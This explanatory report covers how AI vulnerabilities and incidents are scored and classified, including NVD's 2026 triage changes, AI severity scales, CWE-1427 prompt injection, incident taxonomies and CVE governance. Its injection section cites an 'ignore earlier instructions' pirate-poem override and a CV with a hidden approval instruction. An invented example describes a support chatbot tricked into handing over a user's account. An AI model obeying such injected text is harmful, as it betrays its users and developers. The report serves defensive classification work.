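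According to the CVE Program's summary of his talk at its July 2026 forum, Ray Carney of the security company Tenable said that a CVE record establishes that a vulnerability exists, but not whether an organisation should fix it first.

### NIST stops scoring everything

On 15 April 2026, NIST stopped trying to analyse every CVE record. NIST (2026) explained that submissions grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and were nearly a third higher in the first three months of 2026 than in the same period a year earlier. Its staff analysed almost 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still couldn't keep up. NIST's Harold Booth told a conference that day that "our backlog keeps increasing too", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

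NIST still lists records outside its priority groups (known exploitation, federal use and critical software) in the NVD, but labels them "Lowest Priority". It does the same with backlogged records from before March 2026. Anyone can e-mail NIST to request an analysis, which it will schedule if it has the resources.

NIST has also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the CNA has supplied one. This applies even to priority records, but its analysts may add a score if they notice that the existing one doesn't fit the guidelines or the public evidence.

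Whether AI software gets priority depends largely on what it can do and who uses it. The definition of critical software covers programs that run with elevated privileges, have direct or privileged access to a network or computing resources, or control access to data, as well as programs that directly depend on such components. An AI agent that can run commands as an administrator would probably qualify. An assistant that federal agencies use would get priority for that reason alone. A small open-source chatbot interface might not get priority, even if thousands of companies had installed it.

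The invented online shop's chat software can read the customer database, but whether that counts as privileged access is debatable. If it doesn't, and no federal agency uses the software, NIST would look at the leak only after somebody had confirmed that attackers were exploiting it. Until then, the supplier's score might be the only severity rating.

A supplier has a reason to play down flaws in its own products. The Copilot records don't show this happening, since Microsoft scored two of the three flaws higher than NIST did. But readers could check this only because NIST had scored them too. If Microsoft published EchoLeak today, its 9.3 would probably be the only score, and readers wouldn't see the disagreement about Scope.

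NIST analysts told Zhang and colleagues that when a record has the status "Analyzed" and shows only the CNA's score, users may assume the NVD agrees with it. That assumption is less safe now that NIST usually doesn't produce its own score for comparison.

### Severity scales made for AI

CVSS works tolerably for a prompt injection that leaks data, because a data leak is a familiar security problem. It is of little use for a model that reveals its training data a fragment at a time, or for an agent whose freedom to act makes an ordinary flaw more dangerous. Several organisations have designed scales for such cases.

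Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023) announced an extension of the guide its security staff already used to rate reports. The current version has four levels: critical, important, moderate and low. A prompt injection that steals another user's data is critical if the victim doesn't have to do anything and important if the victim has to click. A prompt injection that only changes what the model writes gets no severity level.

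The scale avoids the argument about Scope because the level doesn't depend on how many systems are involved. But its most important distinction is whether a user has to act, which is one of the metrics that raters in the survey disagreed about. The guide distinguishes zero clicks from "one or more clicks", but an employee can set off the attack by typing a question to an assistant, without clicking on anything the attacker sent.

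For attacks that extract information from a model, the level depends on how sensitive the information is:

| What the attacker obtains | If it is highly confidential or confidential | If it is public |
|---|---|---|
| A working copy of the model | Critical | Low |
| Individual records from the training data | Important | Low |
| Another user's input | Important | Low |
| Whether a certain record was in the training data | Moderate | Low |

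Microsoft counts these attacks as vulnerabilities only if the attacker can be confident enough of the answer, but it doesn't set a numerical threshold for that confidence. It doesn't count extracting a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to a model) as a vulnerability.

Microsoft's severity ranking reflects who is harmed. It places stealing a confidential model, which mainly hurts Microsoft, above recovering confidential records about people from the training data. That is a reasonable priority for a company protecting its products, but a privacy regulator might reverse it. The severity levels also affect what researchers look for, because an earlier version of the rules for Microsoft's AI bug bounty offered payment only for critical and important flaws.

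Microsoft gives no severity level to problems with a model's content, such as hate speech, encouragement of self-harm, unfair treatment of a group, or help with chemical weapons. Staff decide only whether the report is in scope for investigation. This avoids ranking harms that are hard to compare, but outsiders can't tell from Microsoft's scale whether a chatbot that encourages suicide is more urgent than one that swears.

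The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, has drafted an AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) for agents. The draft combines a scoring method with a list of the main security risks of agents, to help organisations decide whether to keep using an agent, restrict its features or switch it off. Raters start with a CVSS 4.0 score and adjust it for features of the agent that could increase the damage.

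This makes sense in principle, because a flaw that lets a stranger give instructions to a program matters more if the program can spend money or write to other agents without asking anyone. But the CVSS rating may already reflect some of these features, for example if the rater recorded damage to other systems the agent can reach. Raters would have to avoid counting the same danger twice.

A review of version 0.8, *OWASP AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)*, noted that the weights were still being validated. Version 0.8 also had no rule for how an AIVSS score should relate to a CVE record or an NVD score. If a supplier published both scores, a security team might see two scores out of ten for the same flaw without knowing which should take precedence.

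PointGuard AI's commercial *AI Security Severity Index (AISSI)* combines five metrics, including the importance of the affected systems (25%), how easily the problem spreads (20%) and how far attackers have got in exploiting it (15%). The company gives more weight to observed damage than to potential worst-case damage. EchoLeak, with no known exploitation, would therefore rate as less severe on this scale than under CVSS, where the base score does not depend on whether anyone has exploited the flaw.

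Anyone who relies on these scales needs to know whether two people would give the same flaw the same rating. Microsoft's guide doesn't report testing this. The study by Wunder and colleagues would be fairly easy to repeat with AI flaws. Several dozen security staff could rate the same ten prompt injections and data leaks under CVSS 4.0, Microsoft's guide and AIVSS, then rate them again some months later. The results would show whether the newer scales reduce disagreement or only measure different things.

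### Rating harm that has already happened

Rating an incident differs from scoring a vulnerability because the rater considers what a failure did, not what an attacker could do with it. The same flaw can therefore rate high as a vulnerability and low as an incident. Microsoft scored EchoLeak as a critical vulnerability, but nobody is known to have exploited it, so there was no known harm to rate. The shop's chatbot leak might also look like a small incident, because it exposed only one address.

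The simplest incident ratings have two levels. The OECD and the EU, for example, separate serious incidents from the rest. Finer scales require raters to compare unlike harms, such as one death with 10,000 exposed medical records, or a false arrest with a large financial loss. CVSS requires few such comparisons because it covers only harm to data and systems.

Missing facts also make severity harder to judge. A news story may not include how many people an AI system affected, and the first reports of an accident may not include whether the victim recovered. The range of Mengesha and colleagues' estimate for chatbots and self-harm in 2025 was so wide that it could easily cover more than one severity level.

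MIT's AI Incident Tracker has a language model rate the severity of incidents from the AI Incident Database. The tracker can therefore cover the whole database, which human volunteers have struggled to do with other classification schemes. A model can also apply the same instructions to every record without fatigue.

But a model that gives the same answer every time may be repeating the same mistake. To test it properly, researchers would have to compare its ratings of a sample of incidents with those of several people working independently. They would also need to report how often those people agreed with each other. If two experts chose the same severity level only 60% of the time, a model that matched one of them 60% of the time might be doing as well as anybody could.

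Most incidents are probably not severe, so a model could score well overall by rating nearly everything as minor. A test should therefore report separately how many deaths and serious injuries the model missed. The raters would also need the same sources as the model. Otherwise, someone who remembered a later court ruling might rate an incident as severe when the articles in its record described only a complaint.

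## Why do category schemes for AI failures disagree?

Category schemes for AI failures often disagree because they sort failures by different properties. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) separates schemes that classify why an incident happened from schemes that classify the harm it did. Other schemes sort by the attacker's method, or by the stage of a system's life at which the problem arose. The online shop's chatbot leak could correctly be labeled "missing authorization" (a cause), "prompt injection" (an attack method), "loss of privacy" (a harm) and "after deployment" (a stage). Someone who compared one registry's chart of causes with another's chart of harms might therefore think the registries had recorded different events.

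MIT FutureTech, a research group, has counted at least 74 frameworks for AI risk, according to *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026). Designers tested some of the best-known schemes on small samples. According to *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), they used 39 incident reports for AIAAIC's scheme and between 41 and about 100 incidents for the two main schemes on the AI Incident Database (AIID).

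People can also disagree when they apply the same scheme to the same case. Security teams have had 20 years to deal with this problem in CWE, the catalogue of weakness types they use.

### How CWE sorts weaknesses

MITRE's *History* traces CWE back to 1999, when the team that ran the CVE list sorted vulnerabilities into rough groups. Companies that sold code-checking tools needed finer groups to specify what each tool could find, so in 2005 MITRE sorted more than 1,500 real vulnerabilities into 290 types. The first CWE list followed in 2006 and also drew on schemes from industry and universities. MITRE added content for mobile apps in 2014 and hardware in 2020. Version 5.0, from October 2026, has 956 weaknesses.

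The catalogue is a hierarchy because its users need different amounts of detail. MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products* describes four levels:

| Level | How specific it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pillar | The most abstract kind of weakness | Failing to control access properly |
| Class | Usually independent of any language or technology | CWE-77, command injection |
| Base | Specific enough to suggest ways to detect and prevent it | CWE-78, injection of operating system commands |
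| Variant | Usually tied to one language or technology | CWE-95, injection into code that a program evaluates as it runs |

Two people who choose CWE-77 and CWE-78 for the same flaw disagree by only one level of the CWE hierarchy, and a researcher can still count both answers under CWE-77. This is harder with a flat list of categories.

MITRE also arranges the same weaknesses in several *views* for different users. MITRE's *CWE-77* lists command injection in a view of the complete hierarchy, a view for designing software and a simplified view for labelling published vulnerabilities. NIST's analysts use the simplified view, which includes CWE-77 but not CWE-1427, the newer entry for prompt injection. A supplier might therefore label a flaw CWE-1427 while NIST labels it CWE-77, even if they agree about what went wrong.

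Each CWE entry also has a label that controls whether it can be used to classify real vulnerabilities. Base entries such as CWE-78 are usually "allowed". CWE-77 requires "careful review", and MITRE notes that people often write "command injection" when they mean the more specific CWE-78. MITRE discourages using some other entries and prohibits using views and informal groups of weaknesses, because these aren't weaknesses themselves.

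MITRE's *News & Events* (2026) summarises a podcast in which CWE staff discussed common mistakes people still make, especially choosing an entry that is too broad or that MITRE discourages. They advised labelling the underlying weakness and not only its impact. The label "data leak", for instance, describes what the shop's chatbot did but gives a programmer little idea of what to repair.

CWE 5.0 renamed "categories" as "groupings" because people had long confused them with classes. It also added fields for a weakness's "dimensions", the features that distinguish it from similar weaknesses. For CWE-77, these include the behaviour (improper neutralization), the input (special elements) and the thing affected (a command). The new version also added an "overlaps" link for the uncommon case in which two weaknesses partly overlap.

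### How CWE added AI

MITRE's AI Working Group reviews AI weaknesses proposed by the public, decides which are within CWE's scope and helps write them up. Cisco, whose subsidiary Robust Intelligence helped lead the group, says the group's first results came in July 2024. They were a new entry, CWE-1426, for software that doesn't properly check a generative model's output, and a revised entry, CWE-1039, for recognition systems that can be fooled by slightly altered images or sounds.

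Prompt injection took longer to get a CWE entry. The change history on *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a page from CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, credits two public proposals from 2023. Max Rattray of the security company Praetorian submitted another in June 2024, and the working group commented on it. MITRE published the result as CWE-1427 in November 2024 and placed it under CWE-77, command injection.

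In September 2025 the CWE Program (2025) added CWE-1434, which covers badly chosen settings for a generative model. Some of these settings control how randomly the model chooses words, and poor values can cause too many errors. At the time, MITRE knew of no clear example among CVE records. In a note reproduced in CVE Find's *CWE-1434 Detail*, MITRE suggests that people may report the damage, such as an attacker running code, without mentioning the settings that contributed to it.

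MITRE grouped the catalogue's AI-related entries in a new view in April 2026. Only four of the view's 17 weaknesses are specific to AI: the three new entries and CWE-1039. The other 13 are familiar software weaknesses, such as missing authorization, that also occur in AI products. MITRE explains that many publicly reported AI vulnerabilities result from such weaknesses. It also acknowledges that people still struggle to distinguish common attacks on AI from the weaknesses that allow them.

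The October release lets MITRE record when a weakness arises in an AI system's development. The entry for prompt injection, for example, now lists "AI: Training" as a stage at which developers can introduce the weakness. One entry can therefore cover both a cause and a stage, without a separate scheme for each.

### Is prompt injection ordinary injection?

In ordinary injection, a program builds a command partly from outside text, and that text changes what the command does. CWE-1427 applies this idea to prompts. It covers products that combine outside text with the developer's instructions in such a way that the language model cannot tell them apart.

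One of MITRE's examples shows why this is a natural fit. A chatbot explains the difference between any two CWE entries, and an attacker types a CWE number followed by an order to ignore earlier instructions and write a pirate poem. The developer can stop this by accepting only "CWE-" followed by digits, much as programmers have long checked input to other programs.

Classifying prompt injection as an injection weakness lets security teams use their existing training and review procedures. MITRE considers the distinction between instructions and data less important than many AI researchers do. It classifies insecure behaviour, whether that behaviour comes from a program's code, its settings or the data behind a model.

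But the pirate poem is an unusually easy case, because a CWE number has a fixed format. The shop's customers have to describe their problems in ordinary sentences, so the shop can't restrict their messages to digits.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues against comparing the two attacks. Unlike a database, a language model has no separate channel for commands. It predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text it has received. A job applicant could hide "approve this CV for interview" in a CV, and a model asked only to score the CV might obey.

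Schneier (2024), in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, compared language models to the old telephone network, which also mixed data with commands. Telephone companies fixed the problem by separating the two. Schneier argued that this won't work for language models, because people want the data to affect what the model does. Developers can block individual attacks once they know about them, but not the whole class.

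David C would treat prompt injection as a case of the *confused deputy*, a program that someone tricks into using its special privileges for them. CWE lists the confused deputy separately, as CWE-441. A developer can normally fix a confused deputy, but he thinks a language model will always be "inherently confusable", so the developer has to limit what it can do. For example, a model that reads strangers' e-mails shouldn't be able to use tools that the strangers couldn't use themselves.

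The category matters because it suggests a fix. MITRE rates cleaning up users' input as highly effective against CWE-1427, whereas David C warns that attackers can rephrase a malicious instruction in endless ways. Heeding his warning seems safer for any chatbot that accepts free text. But that doesn't make CWE-1427's place in the catalogue wrong, since both kinds of injection begin when a stranger's text is treated as an instruction. MITRE could keep it there and use the new "overlaps" link to connect it with the confused deputy. As of November 2026, CIRCL listed only the link to command injection.

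CWE-1427 is also narrower than the everyday term "prompt injection". MITRE warns that another entry may fit better if the malicious instructions came from a third party's material, such as a web page, or if the case is a jailbreak. CIRCL's site linked 29 vulnerabilities to CWE-1427 in November 2026. One was in DeepSeek-Reasonix, an open-source AI tool, and VulDB also labeled it CWE-349, which covers accepting untrusted data along with trusted data. A researcher who searched for CWE-1427 alone would probably miss many prompt injections filed only under another number.

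### Sorting incidents by harm

CWE is of little use for classifying a deepfake that humiliates someone, since the software may have worked as its developers intended. The scheme from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) covers such cases because it classifies harm. Its annotators look for tangible harm, which is an observable injury, loss or damage, and intangible harm, which people usually can't observe directly. A violation of someone's rights is intangible, and whether it counts as harm can depend on social norms.

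*Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) explains that CSET's definition of AI harm requires four elements. Annotators using the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* record each element separately: whether there was harm, who suffered it, whether an AI system was involved, and whether they can link the system's behaviour directly to the harm. This makes it easier to find the source of a disagreement. For example, two annotators might agree that a family lost its benefits but disagree about whether the algorithm was AI.

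A specific victim must be identifiable in principle for harm to count as tangible, but for intangible harm annotators look for a recognisable class or group of people, which can be as broad as "Twitter users".

Annotators can answer many of the questions "yes", "no" or "maybe". Some questions have strict instructions. An annotator should record discrimination only if there is clear evidence that it occurred, not because they expect the system to be biased, and should mark the answer as unsure if accounts conflict.

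Two annotators classify each incident independently. Others review their work, and CSET checks a random selection before publication. According to Paeth and colleagues, CSET also added questions about an incident's setting to focus annotators on essential details, which made their answers more alike. Some disagreement remained, partly because annotators have different cultural and personal experiences. They found intangible harm especially difficult to classify because they often couldn't tell whether it had happened or had only been possible.

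Paeth and colleagues don't quantify the remaining disagreement. The AIID lists one annotator's classifications as a separate scheme, so an outsider with both annotators' answers could calculate it. It would be worth calculating for each question, since annotators probably agree much more about how many people died than about whether somebody's rights were violated.

### Sorting incidents by technical cause

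The Goals, Methods and Failures scheme (GMF), by Nikiforos Pittaras and Sean McGregor, classifies incidents by what the system was for, which technology it used and what technical fault led to the harm. For the Tesla that mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light, an annotator might enter driving as the goal and image recognition as the method. The failure is harder to classify because the developers might have trained the system on too few pictures of a low yellow moon, or a later part of the software might have failed to use evidence that the light never got closer.

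News reports rarely settle such questions, so GMF annotators mark each label as "known" or "potential". They also save the passage they relied on and explain their reasoning. If Tesla later published a technical account, another editor could check the old explanation and change "potential" to "known".

Marking labels in this way lets two annotators record different theories without either having to be wrong. But researchers then have to decide whether to count the potential labels, since counting them with the rest treats guesses as findings and dropping them may leave few incidents to study.

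Paeth and colleagues found two other problems with GMF. A long-running incident may involve several versions of a system with different technologies and faults, so a single set of labels may not describe it well. Some incidents, such as a deepfake that deceives voters, have no technical failure to classify. GMF annotators can leave such cases out, but charts based on GMF then omit much of the deliberate misuse in the AIID.

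CSET's scheme can include the deepfake because it doesn't require a malfunction. A researcher who switches between the schemes may therefore change which incidents are in the sample, as well as how they are labeled.

### Attempts to combine the schemes

The MIT AI Risk Repository, a collection of AI risks from earlier frameworks, keeps causes and harms in two separate schemes. The causal one has three parts: whether a human or an AI caused the problem, whether it was intentional, and whether it came before or after the system's release. The other scheme sorts risks into seven domains:

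1. Discrimination and toxicity
2. Privacy and security
3. Misinformation
4. Malicious actors and misuse
5. Human-computer interaction
6. Socioeconomic and environmental harms
7. AI system safety, failures and limitations

MIT's AI Incident Tracker applies both schemes to incidents from the AIID, but only some of the domains describe harm. Misuse is something a person does, a system failure is a cause, and a loss of privacy is an effect, so one incident can easily belong in all three.

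For RiskNet, the collection of incidents built from news articles, Zhang and colleagues combined MIT's two schemes with the risk levels in the EU's AI Act. Each incident gets one risk level, one of eight combinations of causes, and as many domains as apply. Readers can then look for, say, accidental privacy failures in high-risk systems.

The risk levels are an awkward addition because the Act bases them mainly on how a system is used, not on the result of a particular event. An incident in which a low-risk system contributes to a death could therefore get a lower risk level than a high-risk system's mistake that somebody corrects in a minute. Zhang and colleagues count 25 subdomains within MIT's domains, while *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* counts 24, so anyone who merges two collections should check that both used the same version.

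*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) used a language model to translate between schemes. People had already labeled MIT's risks under one scheme, and the model added labels from a second, by Google DeepMind. It also classified AIID incidents under both schemes, so the researchers could compare the risks that experts and developers had foreseen with the harms reported in the news. The model classified each incident three times, and the researchers kept the labels it chose at least twice, which removes some random errors but not errors the model makes consistently.

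### How often do people and models agree?

Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement that two people would reach by chance. The formula is:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two people each decide whether 100 incidents involved intangible harm, and they agree on 90. If each says "yes" half the time, they would agree on about 50 by chance, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) ÷ 0.50 = 0.80. But if each says "yes" to 90 incidents, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa falls to (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18 = 0.44, even though they still agree on 90. When one answer is much more common than the other, a low kappa doesn't always mean that people disagreed often.

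Three recent projects compared people's labels with one another's and with a language model's:

| What they labelled | Kappa between people | Kappa between the model and people |
|---|---|---|
| Whether an incident matched a question about injuries from self-driving cars | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Whether an incident matched a question about chatbots | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| How people and institutions responded to an incident | 0.76 | 0.84 and 0.88 |
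| Which workplace tasks were involved in an incident | 0.89 | 0.76, then 0.97 |

The figures for self-driving cars and chatbots come from Mengesha and colleagues, who used Claude 3.5 Haiku, now an old model. They averaged the results over only a few pairs of raters and describe the exercise as a sanity check. One pair had a perfect score on the chatbot question, but the researchers didn't trust it because the human rater might have seen the model's answers.

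*When AI Fails, What's Next?* reports an overall kappa of 0.76 between two annotators, but agreement varied widely by category. For measures against conflicts of interest, kappa was only 0.17. An average can make a scheme look reliable even if one of its categories isn't, so a researcher who studies conflicts of interest needs the lower figure.

The workplace figures are from *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026). Two researchers labelled 100 incidents, agreed on the answers, and compared them with the model's. They then revised the model's instructions and tested it again on the same 100 incidents. Agreement (kappa) rose from 0.76 to 0.97, but some of that gain may be specific to those incidents, so a better test would have used another 100 that nobody had looked at while rewriting the instructions.

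In the other two projects, the model agreed with people more than people agreed with one another. This could happen if the model gives fairly conventional answers while each person has different quirks. The agreement is encouraging for anyone who wants to classify thousands of incidents cheaply, but it doesn't show that the answers are right, because the model and the people may make the same mistakes.

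None of these projects tested CSET's, GMF's or MIT's categories. Deciding whether an incident involved a self-driving car is probably easier than deciding whether it involved intangible harm, so the figures can't replace a test of those schemes.

### One hijacked account under four schemes

In another invented example, an attacker opens the support chat of a photo-sharing service, poses as a wedding photographer named Mira, and claims to have lost access to her e-mail. He adds that a supervisor has already checked his identity. The chatbot can change the recovery address on any account. It changes Mira's to his, and he resets her password. Mira is locked out for nine days and loses a booking worth €900. The attacker also reads her private messages.

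| Scheme | Likely labels | What two people might dispute |
|---|---|---|
| CWE | CWE-862, missing authorization | Whether it is prompt injection (CWE-1427) or excessive privileges (CWE-250) |
| CSET | Tangible harm to a specific person | Whether there was intangible harm too |
| GMF | Goal: customer support. Method: language model. Failure: no proper identity check | Whether the cause is known or only potential |
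| MIT | Privacy and security; a human, acting intentionally, after release | Whether it is misuse or a system failure, and whether the AI was the cause |

The CWE label depends on which mistake one thinks the company should have avoided. CWE-862 is the best choice because the attacker's story wouldn't have mattered if the service had required a code from Mira's phone before changing the address. CWE-250, which MITRE also calls "excessive agency", would fit if the chatbot had no need to change recovery addresses. CWE-1427 seems weaker because the attacker mostly told a lie that might also have fooled a human clerk. It would fit better if he had typed a message that looked like an instruction from the chatbot's developer.

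Under CSET's scheme, the lost booking counts as a tangible harm. If Mira had lost no money, annotators might have had only the private messages to consider, and would have had to decide whether reading them was an intangible harm and whether Mira belonged to a suitable group, such as the service's users. They would probably agree that the chatbot acted without a human watching, which CSET records as its highest level of autonomy.

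A GMF annotator who had only a newspaper story would probably mark the missing identity check as a potential cause. With the company's own report, the annotator could mark it as a known cause. But if the report revealed that the company had told the chatbot to accept a customer's word, the annotator might conclude that the chatbot had followed a bad company policy and that the AI had no technical failure. The incident could then fall outside GMF, even though Mira's experience was the same.

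Under MIT's domains, the case falls under privacy and security because Mira lost control of her account and messages. It also counts as misuse because the attacker deliberately gave the chatbot false information, and as a system failure because the chatbot accepted it. These labels describe the loss, the attacker's behaviour and the system's behaviour, so choosing only one would leave out useful facts about the other two.

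MIT's causal scheme has a similar problem. The attacker was a human who acted intentionally after release, while the developer who left out the identity check was a human who acted unintentionally before release. Arguably, the AI also caused the harm unintentionally by changing the address. RiskNet lets annotators choose only one of these combinations, so if they chose the attacker's, that field would not record the developer's mistake.

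### Do several labels solve the problem?

Allowing several labels would keep all three of MIT's domains in Mira's case. RiskNet does this for domains, and *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) does it for the ways AI agents fail. The registry gives each record within its scope one or more labels from an OWASP list of agent risks. It also marks cases that don't fit the list, so editors don't have to force an unfamiliar failure into the nearest category.

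People then have to agree on how many labels to use. If one annotator files Mira's case under security and misuse, and another files it under security and system failure, they share one of the three labels they used between them. This proportion, called the Jaccard index, is 0.33 here, even though the two may understand the case in the same way. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* reports an index of 0.66 between the two annotators, and between 0.76 and 0.81 between each annotator and the model.

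Totals also become harder to interpret. If 60 of 100 incidents involve security and 50 involve misuse, at least 10 involve both, but readers can't tell from the totals whether the overlap is 10 or 50. A registry would have to publish the labels for each incident and warn readers not to add up the category totals.

A plain list of labels doesn't show how they are related, but CWE can record a *chain*, in which one weakness leads to another. In one of MITRE's examples, an attacker used prompt injection in a tool that writes database queries, which led the tool to run the attacker's code. An unordered list of "prompt injection" and "code injection" wouldn't show which came first, or where a repair would have stopped the attack.

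Incident registries could record method, cause, harm and stage in separate fields. Mira's record could list "deception of a chatbot" as the method, "missing identity check" as the cause, and "loss of income" and "loss of privacy" as harms. The stage would be "after release" for the attack and "during design" for the missing check. Editors could still disagree about what to enter in each field, but they would no longer have to choose between a cause and a harm.

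## Who runs a registry, and who can overrule it?

The people who run a registry choose its categories and its rules on admission, duplicates and disputes. In CVE, several organisations share this power. MITRE manages the programme, CISA pays for it, a Board approves the rules, and more than 530 CNAs decide which flaws get an identifier. The AI registries are far smaller, and in most of them one group does nearly everything.

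### From a voting board to 530 authorities

CVE was created because security tools and databases in the late 1990s each had their own names for vulnerabilities, so a company that ran two scanners couldn't easily tell whether they had found the same vulnerability. David Mann and Steven Christey of MITRE proposed a common list in *Towards a Common Enumeration of Vulnerabilities* (1999). The list had 321 entries in its first year, according to Rijo's *CVE* (2026).

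An editorial board with members from security companies, universities and other organisations voted on candidate entries. Members could accept a candidate, ask for changes or reject it. This gave competing companies a say in the list, which probably made them more willing to use it. But voting on every flaw became impractical as the number of flaws grew, and the board now concentrates on rules and policy.

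By the mid-2010s MITRE could not assign identifiers fast enough, and researchers complained of long waits. The programme responded by recruiting many more CNAs, so that suppliers and research groups could assign identifiers themselves. The earliest rules for CNAs listed in VulDB's *CNA Rules* took effect in September 2016. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Rules* (2020) describes a hierarchy, with Roots above the ordinary CNAs and a CNA of last resort for cases that nobody else covers.

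The CVE Program's *News & Events* (2021) reported 182 CNAs in September 2021, and its *Wiz Added as CVE Numbering Authority (CNA)* (2024) reported 400 in August 2024. Cybersecurity Dive reported more than 530 two years later. The growth shortened the queue at MITRE, but hundreds of organisations now interpret the same rules, and many of them do so for their own products.

### The funding scare of April 2025

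Adding CNAs did not reduce the programme's dependence on one sponsor. In April 2025 MITRE warned that its contract to run CVE was about to expire, and CISA extended it at the last moment. Computer Weekly's *Amid uncertainty, Armis becomes newest CVE numbering authority* said the programme had come "close to shutting down altogether". O'Flaherty (2026) recalls in *CISA's CVE program shake-up* that critics called it a single point of failure. The CNAs could not simply have carried on alone, because they reserve identifiers and publish records through the programme's shared systems.

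Some of the Board's members responded by announcing the CVE Foundation, a nonprofit meant to end the programme's reliance on a single government. The foundation has not taken over the programme. One obstacle is that MITRE owns the CVE trademark, according to the CVE Program's contact page, so a successor would probably need MITRE's agreement to use the name.

The EU's vulnerability database, run by its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, opened in May 2025, although European law had called for one before the scare. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the database is built around CVE identifiers and that ENISA's Nuno Rodrigues Carvalho does not think it duplicates effort. ENISA is also a Root in the CVE Program, and *Policy Pulse* (2026) reported in July that ENISA had appointed a new CNA. The database gives Europe its own copy of the information and some of the expertise to manage it. If CVE stopped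 issuing identifiers, though, ENISA would still need another common way to name new flaws.

GCVE, which Luxembourg's CIRCL started in 2025, departs further from CVE. Each participating organisation has its own number, which forms part of every identifier it issues, and existing CVE identifiers use the number zero. Participants therefore don't have to request identifiers from a central body, and could keep issuing them if MITRE's systems went offline. However, they set their own policies, and two of them could each assign an identifier to the same flaw without breaking any rule.

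Lindsey Cerkovnik, who led CISA's work on CVE, tried to reassure a conference audience in April 2026 that contracts and funding were secure, adding that "funding has never been an issue." Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) reports that she declined to give specifics. She may have meant that the money was always available and only the contract was late. Without a published amount or end date, outsiders can't judge how secure the programme is.

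Congress could make the arrangement more durable by writing CISA's role into law through the annual defence bill, a plan reported in June (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA's role in cyber vulnerability program*). In August, officials warned that rigid rules could limit the programme's ability to adapt (DiMolfetta, 2026, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*). A law would make it harder for a contract to lapse unnoticed, but it would also tie CVE more closely to the US government, a dependence the CVE Foundation's founders wanted to end.

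In September 2026 CISA published a plan to improve CVE's governance, participation, data systems and records. The main reason, O'Flaherty reports, is the volume of records: CNAs had published more than 67,000 that year by mid-September, and forecasters expected 96,000 by the end of December. The experts quoted by Starks (2026) in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* were sceptical, partly because CISA hadn't released baseline figures for measuring improvement. A month later Cerkovnik, the agency's vulnerability response chief, was preparing to leave, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years*.

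Some of the programme's leaders have doubts too. Katie Noble, a Board member who leads Intel's response to flaws in its products, told a conference in August that she didn't think CVE could keep up with the current number of vulnerabilities. Microsoft's Lisa Olson, also on the Board, said CVE had to "rise to the moment" or a competing system might replace it.

### What the CVE Board can do

The CVE Board had 24 members in August 2026, according to its minutes. Three were from CISA, one was from MITRE and one was from NIST. Many of the others worked for software or hardware companies, such as Microsoft, Red Hat, Broadcom and Panasonic. The minutes list nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic.

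The CVE Program's Board must approve every change to the program's rules, after giving notice and letting participants comment. Only the Board can grant a CNA an exception to the rules. It also makes the final decision when CNAs disagree about their scopes, and it can revoke a CNA's status for serious or repeated violations. The Roots, rather than the Board, normally make the final decision in disputes about whether a particular flaw is a vulnerability.

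MITRE is the programme's Secretariat, a Top-Level Root and a CNA of last resort. If MITRE, acting as a CNA of last resort, refuses to assign an identifier, anyone who thinks the refusal was wrong would therefore take the complaint to MITRE as the Top-Level Root before other Roots could consider it.

A dispute over "bundling" tested the CVE Board's authority in 2026. One CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) had been grouping several vulnerabilities in a single record, which it defended as a more efficient way to handle the large number of vulnerabilities. At the Board's meeting on 5 August, participants objected that security tools need to identify each vulnerability separately. But the rules only recommended separate identifiers, so the CNA hadn't clearly broken them.

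By the CVE Board's meeting on 2 September, barely two weeks after approving version 4.2.0 of the rules, members planned to turn the relevant recommendations into requirements. They also asked for escalating steps against CNAs that don't comply, from a notice and retraining to possible removal. A gradual approach is sensible because a large supplier is hard to remove. Its products would still have flaws, and someone with less information would have to assign their CVE IDs.

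### How the right of first refusal works

For a single flaw, the supplier usually has more influence than the Board. The CNA with the most appropriate scope, often the product's supplier, must get the first chance to assign an identifier. An episode of We Speak CVE presents this right as a new fundamental concept of the 2024 rules. If that CNA doesn't assign one, the next step depends mostly on whether the flaw is already public.

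| Situation | What happens next |
|---|---|
| The flaw is public, and the CNA has announced in advance that it won't number such flaws | A Root decides whether there is a vulnerability |
| The flaw is public, and the CNA refuses or doesn't answer within 72 hours | A Root decides |
| The flaw isn't public, and the CNA thinks there is no vulnerability | The requester has to open a dispute |
| The flaw isn't public, and the CNA agrees that it is a vulnerability but won't number it | The requester can go to a CNA of last resort |
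| The CNA accepts requests only under restrictive terms | The requester can go to another CNA |

Suppose a researcher publishes a flaw at noon on Monday and immediately asks the supplier for an identifier. If the supplier hasn't answered by noon on Thursday, the decision passes to a Root. If the Root is told immediately and agrees that there is a vulnerability, it must have another CNA assign the identifier by noon on Sunday.

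The 72-hour limit applies only once a flaw is public. While a flaw is secret, the supplier must respond "in a timely manner", which the rules don't define in days. Researchers therefore have less leverage while they keep a flaw secret. If the supplier doesn't answer, they can trigger the 72-hour limit by publishing the flaw, but this also tells attackers about it.

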